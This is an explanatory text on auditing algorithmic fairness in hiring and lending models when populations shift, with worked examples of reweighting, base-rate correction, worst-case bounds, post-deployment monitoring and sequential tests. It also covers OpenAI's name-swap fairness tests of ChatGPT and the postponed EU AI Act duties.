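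Auditors can sometimes estimate the gap for a deployment population using only summary figures about that population. In the previous example, the benchmark had equal numbers of warehouse and office jobs. For an employer with 90% warehouse jobs, an auditor needs only the employer's job counts to get the 4.8-point gap, by giving warehouse pairs a weight of 1.8 and office pairs a weight of 0.2. The weighted estimate from 1,000 pairs is then about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 610.

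### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't replace missing cases. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 test cases are career changers, who will make up a quarter of the new population. Each career changer gets a weight of 25, so a quarter of the estimate depends on 10 people, and the effective number of cases falls to 147.

If the test data contain no career changers, the weighted estimate describes only the other applicants, but the auditor can still give a range for the TPR. If career changers will be a quarter of qualified applicants and the model selects 90% of the other qualified applicants, the TPR will be between 67.5%, if the model rejects every qualified career changer, and 92.5%, if it selects them all.

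Reweighting also fails when the relation between features and outcome changes. If a warehouse automates its heavy lifting and the same kinds of people apply, every weight is 1. The estimate then equals the old TPR, even if the model rejects most applicants who now count as qualified. This error cannot be detected from unlabelled files. The same error can occur when people with identical files differ in something the files omit.

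### When only base rates have moved

A change in base rates is one such change in the relation between features and outcome. If a smaller share of a group is qualified, an applicant from that group with given features is less likely to be qualified than before, so weighting by features produces a wrong estimate.

Asiaee and Aryan offer a method for this case that needs no new outcomes. It relies on their invariance theorem: if each group's qualified and unqualified members are the same kinds of people as before, the TPR and the false positive rate (FPR) from the test data still hold. The method has five steps:

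1. Calibrate the model on the old data, so that 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance are in fact qualified. Record each group's old base rate.
2. Estimate each group's new base rate from the unlabelled files. One way is to solve the formula for the selection rate: base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the hiring model, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a selection rate of 38% implies a base rate of 30%.
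3. Correct each predicted probability by multiplying its odds by the odds of the new base rate and dividing by the odds of the old one. If the base rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, a prediction of 70% becomes 50%.
4. For each of a range of selection rates, find the pass mark in each group that produces that rate on the new files.
5. Keep the selection rate with the lowest estimated error, which for each group is base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

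Steps 3 to 5 change the decisions, so an auditor who only wants an estimate can stop after step 2 and calculate the share of selected people who are qualified, which is 63% here.

The precision of step 2 depends on how well the model separates qualified from unqualified people. With 500 new files from a group, the 95% margin for the hiring model's base rate is about 7 points, even if the auditor knows the TPR and FPR exactly. For a weaker model with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, it is about 22 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove a general error bound with the same pattern, but they don't specify its constants, so an auditor can't use it to calculate a margin.

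The method was tested on artificial data in which one group's base rate rose from 30% to 50% and the other's fell from 50% to 30%. The equalized odds gap in the table is the sum of the differences between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
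| New pass marks without step 3 | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Full method | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| Pass marks chosen with new outcomes | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

The method nearly achieved demographic parity, but so did the version without the correction. This is expected because the correction moves everyone's probability within a group in the same direction and keeps people in the same order, so a pass mark that selects 40% of the group selects the same people either way. The correction matters for estimating errors and choosing the overall selection rate. Equalizing selection rates also worsened results on the other two criteria.

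Asiaee and Aryan resampled people in the Adult census data to create new base rates, with sex as the attribute. With base rates of 15% and 40%, the method reduced the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With base rates of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 14.9 points to 0.4, and accuracy fell by half a point. They also list COMPAS and a US medical spending survey among their datasets but report no figures for them. In both sets of published results, the researchers constructed the change to fit their assumption.

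When the assumption is wrong, the estimates can be far off. In the earlier example where average skill in a group fell, the true base rate was 30%, but the TPR and FPR also fell and the model selected 34% of the group. Step 2 would estimate a base rate of 23% and would put the share of selected people who are qualified at 54%, although the true share is about 68%. The error is detectable from the formula only when the result is impossible, such as the negative base rate implied by a selection rate of 15%.

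An employer that adopts the new pass marks also needs to know every applicant's group and, in the US, risks a disparate treatment claim.

### When only group shares are known

An auditor may have no files from the target population, only a forecast of who will apply. Changing the share of applicants in each group doesn't change the selection rate within any group, but it can create a gap on a different attribute. Suppose a model selects 50% of younger men, 40% of younger women, 40% of older men and 50% of older women, and that each age group has equal numbers of men and women. If half of the applicants are older, the model selects 45% of each sex. If 80% are older, it selects 42% of men and 48% of women. An auditor who knows only that the older share will be between 50% and 80% can conclude that the gap will be between zero and 6 points.

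In 2022, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a training method called Shifty. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Shifty trains a model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the model's unfairness in the target population. The user supplies the target's group shares, either exactly or as ranges. If the limit is too high, Shifty returns no model.

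Shifty only accepts or rejects models trained on the old data, so it can miss better ones. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* adjusted the data before training and obtained fairer models than Shifty did, with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty had the exact test distribution.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon's *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (September 2026) removes the need for a forecast. Its measure of distance is the change in a group's share of the population, and its guarantee covers every possible share. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall selection rate is

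0.8 − 0.4 × share of the second group

The overall selection rate is always between 40% and 80%, so changing only the mix of groups can move it by at most 40 points, which is the demographic parity gap. The same reasoning applies to the overall TPR when the groups' shares among qualified people change.

The method also keeps the overall rate close to a target, usually the average rate of an ordinary model. The deviation is always largest when the population contains only one group, so its maximum is the gap between the target and the group rate furthest from it. To limit this deviation, the researchers trained 30 simple models on data reweighted to different group shares. They added two models that give everyone the same answer and, in most tests, 20 more trained on partly altered labels. They then looked for an accurate mixture of these models whose rate stayed near the target at 60 different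 group shares.

On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the researchers simulated new mixes by reweighting the test data. Their method had the smallest deviation from the target in every setting. On Adult, however, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when they all had to achieve a small demographic parity gap.

In a harder test using the newer census data, the researchers trained models to predict income on data from California and tested them on 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of people were White. Every method except the ordinary model had a fairness tolerance of one percentage point.

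| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between racial groups (points) | Largest deviation from the target in any state (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Fairness constraint in training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |
| Stability method | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |

The stability method stayed closest to the target rate, but its average gap was five times the tolerance. The method's guarantee covers only changes in the mix of groups, and people in the other states also differed from Californians of the same group. Only Shifty kept the average gap below one point, but its accuracy was much lower and its selection rate was far from the target. On Adult and COMPAS, Shifty returned no model in up to half of runs at some tolerances.

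### The worst case within a set distance

An auditor who doesn't know how the population will change can assume a limit on the change and calculate the worst result within it. Suppose the hiring model starts with base rates of 50% in both groups. If each base rate may move by up to 5 points, each selection rate may move by up to 3 points, and the lowest possible impact ratio is 47 / 53 = 0.89. With a limit of 10 points, the lowest ratio is 44 / 56 = 0.79, below the four-fifths line.

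Chen, Raab and colleagues generalized this approach in 2022 in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They derived upper limits on violations of demographic parity and equalized odds when either the features or the base rates change by a limited amount. They could estimate these limits on real data even when their assumptions held only approximately.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) measures the change between two populations by the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average change to people's features that would turn one population into the other. The distance is 0.01 if every applicant gains 0.01 units of experience, and also if 1% of applicants gain one unit.

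Their audit keeps everyone's group and outcome fixed, so group shares and base rates can't change, but the characteristics of qualified and unqualified people within each group can. Asiaee and Aryan assume the opposite, so each method covers a change that the other excludes.

The auditor calculates the worst case in three steps:

1. For each test case, find the smallest change in features that would reverse the model's decision.
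2. Work out how much each reversal would widen the gap. One reversal changes a group's selection rate by one divided by the size of the group.
3. Reverse the decisions that widen the gap most per unit of distance, until the total distance equals the limit times the number of cases.

Suppose a model selects half of the 800 applicants in Group 1 and half of the 200 in Group 2. The limit is an average distance of 0.01 per applicant, so the auditor can use a total distance of 10. Twenty selected members of Group 2 are 0.1 above the pass mark, 80 rejected members of Group 1 are 0.1 below it, and everyone else is at least 0.5 away. Moving the 20 Group 2 members to below the mark uses a distance of 2 and lowers their group's selection rate from 50% to 40%. Moving the 80 Group 1 members to above the mark uses the other 8 and raises their group's rate from 50% to 60%. The largest possible gap in Group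 1's favor is therefore 20 points. The gap in Group 2's favor can be at most 10 points, so the auditor reports 20.

In their main experiment, Ehyaei and colleagues used squared distances, which make long moves more expensive.

Small groups make the bound wider, because each reversal changes their rate by more. A simpler version, in which nobody may move further than the limit, shows the effect:

worst gap ≤ observed gap + share of cases within the limit of the pass mark / share of cases in the smaller group

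With an observed gap of 2 points and 3% of cases close to the pass mark, the bound is 17 points if the smaller group makes up 20% of the cases and 62 points if it makes up 5%.

Ehyaei and colleagues ran their first experiment on eight datasets, including Adult but not COMPAS. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each dataset and recalculated the fairness metrics for each sample. The results varied widely even when the model stayed the same, so any audit of that size may be unreliable.

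The experiment on the worst-case bound used one dataset of home equity credit applications, with age as the attribute. It involved 10,000 models trained on samples of 1,000 applicants, with the limit set at 0.01. The bound was usually higher than the model's gap on the full dataset, as the theory predicts. Because the samples came from that same dataset, the experiment shows that the bound can protect an auditor from an unlucky sample, but it doesn't test a real change of population.

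To cover both risks, the auditor has to add an allowance for sampling error to the distance. This allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, but it also depends on constants that are hard to calculate for a particular model.

### Choosing the distance

An employer can choose the limit from past data by calculating the distance between applicants in successive years, or between applicants at two branches, and using the largest. For the Wasserstein audit, this requires outcomes from both populations, because the distance compares qualified people only with qualified people and unqualified only with unqualified.

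The limit also depends on how the auditor measures the features. Recording experience in months instead of years makes the same change numerically twelve times as large. For a language model that reads résumés, someone would first have to define the distance between two résumés.

An auditor can avoid choosing a limit by finding how far the population would have to shift for the model to fail. The hiring model stays above the four-fifths line unless the two base rates move in opposite directions by more than about 9 points each. People who know the local labour market can then judge whether such a change is likely. Kilbertus and colleagues' sensitivity analysis for causal models can also be run in reverse to find the point at which a model would fail. An auditor who sets a limit should fix it before seeing the results, as with the margin in an equivalence test.

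A limit wide enough to include every plausible population may also include absurd ones. Taturyan and colleagues make this point about limits on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between populations. If a group makes up 20% of the test data, the limit must be at least 1.15 to include every population in which the group's share is between 10% and 90%.

That limit also allows any population made up of half the test cases, since its divergence is only 0.69. If the model selects half of each group, one such population contains only the selected members of the small group and the rejected members of the large one. The gap there is 100 points, the largest possible, so the bound for this model would be 100 points whatever the real applicants were like.

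A large worst-case gap therefore doesn't show that a model is unfair. If the worst case is within the acceptable margin, the model passes for every population the limit covers. If the observed gap is small but the worst case exceeds the margin, the auditor can't tell whether the model would pass in deployment. More test cases from the smallest group would help, as would facts that rule out some of the populations, such as a reliable forecast of group shares. A small labelled sample from the target population may be better still. With outcomes for 400 qualified people from a group, an auditor can measure a TPR of 80% to within about 4 points without assuming anything about how the population changed.

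| Method | Data needed | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on target files | Target files with group membership, but no outcomes | The files represent the people the model will meet | Selection rates and matched-pair results, within sampling error |
| Reweighting | Test cases with outcomes, and the target's features | The same features imply the same chance of being qualified, and the test data include every type of person | Estimated error rates, within sampling error |
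| Label-free correction | Test cases with outcomes, and target files with group membership | Only base rates and group shares have changed | Estimated base rates, accuracy and predictive parity, within sampling error |
| Shifty | Training data, and exact or approximate group shares | People within each group are the same as before | An upper limit on unfairness at those shares, with a chosen level of confidence |
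| Stability method | Training data with outcomes and group membership | People within each group are the same as before | A limit on how far the overall selection rate or TPR can move, for any mix of groups |
| Wasserstein audit | Test cases with outcomes, and a maximum distance | Group shares and base rates are unchanged, and features change by no more than the maximum | An upper limit on the gap, with high probability if the sample is large enough |

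## Monitoring fairness after deployment

A fairness estimate made before release depends on assumptions about the people a model will assess. Once the model is in use, an employer can check those assumptions against real applicants if someone keeps the right records.

Many monitoring tools don't measure fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a 2017 checklist for putting machine learning into production includes seven monitoring tests, none of which covers fairness. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two free toolkits, measure fairness only at a single point in time, while Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias metrics on live data at regular intervals. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that lets users write a fairness requirement as a short formula and see how well a running system meets it.

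### What to record

For each decision, the employer should store:

- the date, the position and the applicant's group, if known
- the input the model received
- the score, the pass mark, the decision and any change a recruiter made to it
- the version of the model and the exact prompt
- the outcome, once somebody knows it

An auditor can use these records to calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each position, which pymetrics's pooled figures did not show. If a position has few applicants, the auditor should combine several months of data for that position before combining it with other positions.

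The auditor should also compare the inputs with the test data, separately for each group. If one group makes up 5% of applicants and its average experience falls by two years, the average for all applicants falls by only 0.1 years, which would barely show on a chart of the whole pool. A change in inputs means that the error rates from the original test may be out of date, though it doesn't show that the model has become less fair. The model may itself cause the change. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that a system's past decisions can affect its future inputs, as when people from a group that the model often rejects stop applying.

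Employers should run a new matched-pair test before they start using a new model, prompt or pass mark. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding company details to the prompt was enough to widen the racial gaps. Vendors can also update a model without telling their clients. An employer can detect many such updates by submitting the same few hundred test résumés every week and checking whether the scores change more than they usually do between identical runs.

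### When group membership is unknown

The simplest remedy is to ask applicants for their race and sex, but many won't answer. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which studies fairness monitoring in hiring, warns that low trust can leave an employer with sparse and biased samples. At pymetrics, only 40% of applicants had reported their race.

The paper proposes secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual data. In a simplified version, an applicant who belongs to a group is recorded as 1 and anyone else as 0. The applicant's computer splits this value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 738 and −737 for a 1, and sends one to the employer and the other to an independent body. Each adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums added together give the size of the group. This may persuade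 more people to answer, but it requires a second trusted organisation and makes errors in the data harder to find. Data will also still be missing for applicants who refuse to answer.

Another option is to infer race from names and addresses. A common method combines the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood with that of people who share the applicant's surname. It assigns some people to the wrong group, which usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

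Suppose a model selects 50% of White applicants and 38% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76. Of the people the method labels White, 10% are Black, and of those it labels Black, 20% are White. The measured selection rates are

Labelled White: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 38% = 48.8%

Labelled Black: 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%

The measured ratio is 0.83, so the model appears to pass the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap of 8.4 points by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 to recover the true gap of 12 points. To learn the error rates, the auditor needs a sample of applicants who reported their race.

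The correction also assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. If the method mostly recognises Black applicants who live in mainly Black neighbourhoods, and the model gives applicants from those neighbourhoods lower scores, the measured gap may be too large. Matched-pair tests avoid the problem because the auditor chooses the group that each version signals.

### When outcomes are late or missing

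Selection rates can be measured immediately, but error rates cannot be measured until outcomes are known. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that loan defaults, for example, may become known only after a long delay. It adds that estimating a model's performance and fairness without outcomes is very hard, and that impossibility theorems limit what any method can do.

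A lender could check fairness using early results, such as defaults in the first year, but these can mislead if one group tends to default sooner than another. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups eventually default, but 6% of the first group and 3% of the second default within a year. A one-year check would show twice the default rate in the first group, although the final rates are equal. The lender can use older loans to estimate how early results relate to final ones in each group, though that relationship may have changed since.

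An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, however long it waits. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, a researcher on the 2026 pymetrics study, recommends that employers periodically advance a small random sample of the applicants that the algorithm would have rejected and track how they perform. She also recommends connecting screening records with performance records, which most organisations keep in separate systems.

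The following example shows what such a sample can reveal. A model assesses 1,000 applicants from one group and selects 380, of whom 240 turn out to be qualified. The employer also advances 62 of the 620 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and finds that six are qualified. Each sampled applicant stands for ten rejected ones, so the model probably missed about 60 qualified people:

Estimated true positive rate = 240 / (240 + 60) = 80%

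The auditor could not have calculated this figure without the sample. But six people are weak evidence, and the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%. The employer would need a larger sample or several rounds of sampling to compare two groups.

The burden on the employer depends on how far the sampled applicants go in the hiring process. Interviewing 62 extra people takes time, and interviewers can only guess who would do the job well. Hiring them would give better evidence, but 56 of the 62 would be unqualified. The employer can reduce the burden by sampling more heavily from applicants just below the pass mark and weighting the results accordingly. Interviewers and managers shouldn't know who came from the sample, because knowing could affect their ratings. Even then, biased performance ratings would distort the result, much as biased callbacks did in Sariola and colleagues' data.

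### Repeated checks and false alarms

An auditor who runs a test at the 5% level on each month's new data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model treats both groups alike. If the auditor instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is about 20%, because the checks share data. That chance keeps rising as the checks continue.

Sequential tests let an auditor check the results at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above a chosen limit. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) develops a version that treats the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the model is fair.

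An auditor who suspects that a model favours men can run a matched-pair test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets a fifth of the current money that the next discordant pair will favour the man. The money grows by 20% if it does and shrinks by 20% if it doesn't. The auditor raises the alarm if the money reaches $20. If the model is fair, each result is equally likely, so the auditor can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

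In the next table, 65% of the discordant pairs favour the man.

| Discordant pairs so far | Favouring the man | Favouring the woman | Auditor's money | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 7 | $2.24 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 26 | 14 | $5.03 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 39 | 21 | $11.30 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 52 | 28 | $25.35 | 6.6 |

McNemar's statistic passes its threshold of 3.84 by the 60th pair, while the betting test needs more than 60 pairs because it allows a check after every one. If only 52% of the pairs favoured the man, bets of a fifth would tend to lose money, and the test would probably never detect the preference. Practical versions therefore adjust the size of the bet as results come in.

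The 5% limit covers one series of bets. An employer that monitors 100 positions separately and wants the same limit for all of them together should wait until it has $2,000 in any one position. At the same rate of growth, that takes about two and a half times as many pairs as monitoring a single position.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for monitors that update a fairness estimate after every decision. Some of these monitors give an error margin that holds at all times simultaneously, which an auditor needs if they may act at any moment. Others give a margin that holds only for each moment taken separately.

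Monitoring can also miss small gaps that persist. SageMaker Clarify raises an alert when the confidence interval for one period lies entirely outside an allowed range. Suppose the employer allows a gap of 2 points, the true gap is 3, and each month's interval extends 4 points either way. The monitor would raise an alert for that group in only about one month in 15.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses a CUSUM monitor, which adds up small excesses from one period to the next:

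new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's gap − allowed gap)

If the alarm is set at a total of 5 points, this monitor would detect the same gap after about five months on average. With no gap, it would give a false alarm about once every 60 years. But a gap of exactly 2 points, which the employer allows, would set it off after about 13 months on average, so the employer should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

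These methods measure fairness up to the present. *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that, without assumptions about how the environment changes, a monitor can easily track the fairness of a finite series of outcomes but not of an infinite one.

### Matched pairs from real traffic

An auditor can also run a matched-pair test on the applications an employer receives:

1. Draw a random sample of recent applications for each position.
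2. Make two versions of each, with names and pronouns that signal different groups, and check the rest of the text for leaked cues.
3. Submit both versions with the employer's current prompt, settings and pass mark. Submit one of them again to measure random variation.
4. Compare the decisions and delete the copies. The real applicant's result doesn't change.

The test then has the right mix of jobs and of borderline candidates. It requires permission to use the real applicants' files for this purpose, but not information about their race or sex. With three extra runs per application, testing 2% of applications would increase the number of model runs by 6%.

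### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

The largest published test of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), studied whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats, usually because its memory feature had stored it.

The researchers took the first messages from real chats and generated new answers to them, changing only the stored name. The names suggested women or men from four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which name had produced which answer, because in early trials it labeled almost any difference harmful when given that information.

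One message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the name Anthony, 95% of the answers were about engineering. With Ashley, about half were. Suppose a rater considers it a harmful stereotype to give Ashley education projects and Anthony engineering projects. Answers also vary at random, so Eloundou and colleagues subtract the pairs in which the stereotype is reversed:

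Net rate = (0.5 × 0.95) − (0.5 × 0.05) = 45%

If both names produced education projects half the time, the two terms would each be 25% and the net rate would be zero. The measure therefore resembles the net gap in a hiring test rather than the flip rate.

The effect was much smaller across ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports an overall net stereotype rate of around 0.1%, and up to around 1% in some domains for older models. Story writing produced the most stereotypes of any task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates of the six models. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality in a sample of 100,000 chats. A net rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 more stereotyped pairs of responses than reversed ones in every million prompts.

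To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information from the chats and had GPT-4o analyse them, so they saw only totals and general descriptions. Human raters therefore checked GPT-4o's judgements on public chats. For gender, GPT-4o agreed with the raters on the direction of the stereotype in 90% of cases. Agreement was 74% for comparisons of Black and White names, 68% for Asian and White names, and 42% for Hispanic and White names, so the results for race are much less reliable. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names misses any bias linked to how people in different groups write or what they ask about.

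OpenAI now uses a later version of the test when it releases models. According to the *GPT-5.5* system card, the user first gives a male or female name and then makes one of more than 600 requests. OpenAI chose requests that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini. Because it considers them about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, it divides the result by ten.

| Model | Published score | Score before division |
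|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The published scores are probably not good estimates for ordinary use, because the divisor is approximate and requests that revealed bias in GPT-4o-mini may not be the ones that reveal it in newer models. If they were, GPT-5.5's rate would be 1.1%, about ten times the overall rate in the original study. The test can compare models on these requests, but it has become a fixed benchmark, so it can't show how the rate changes as people use ChatGPT for different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes the same test.

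OpenAI could return to real traffic to test fairness. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent de-identified conversations, had the new model regenerate the final answer, and estimated how often it would break safety rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports this check for disallowed content and deception, but not for fairness. Having the model answer each conversation twice, with a different name added each time, would turn the check into a matched-pair test.

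### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats most AI systems used in hiring or to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider selling to Spanish employers would therefore have difficulty complying if it used only American résumés.

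Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, the employer or bank that uses the system must monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a fairness metric or a maximum gap.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation delays most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 10 and 26, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and National Law Review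 lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses affected. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start in 2028.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data suited to the setting of use (Article 10) | Providers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| Monitoring during use and keeping logs (Article 26) | Employers, banks and other users | Postponed to the same date |
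| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Providers | Little practical effect before the Chapter III rules apply |
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias | Organisations that test for bias | Wider permission already in force |

Article 72 is less clear-cut than the others because it is in a different chapter. But it requires providers to check compliance with rules in Chapter III, so they have little to check until those rules apply.

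The last row could help with missing group data. EU data protection law treats information about race, religion and health, but not sex or age, as specially sensitive and restricts its use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias in certain cases. Employers still have to persuade applicants to provide the information. EU discrimination law already applies to employers, so a court could hold one liable for a hiring tool's unequal results before the AI Act requires anyone to monitor them.
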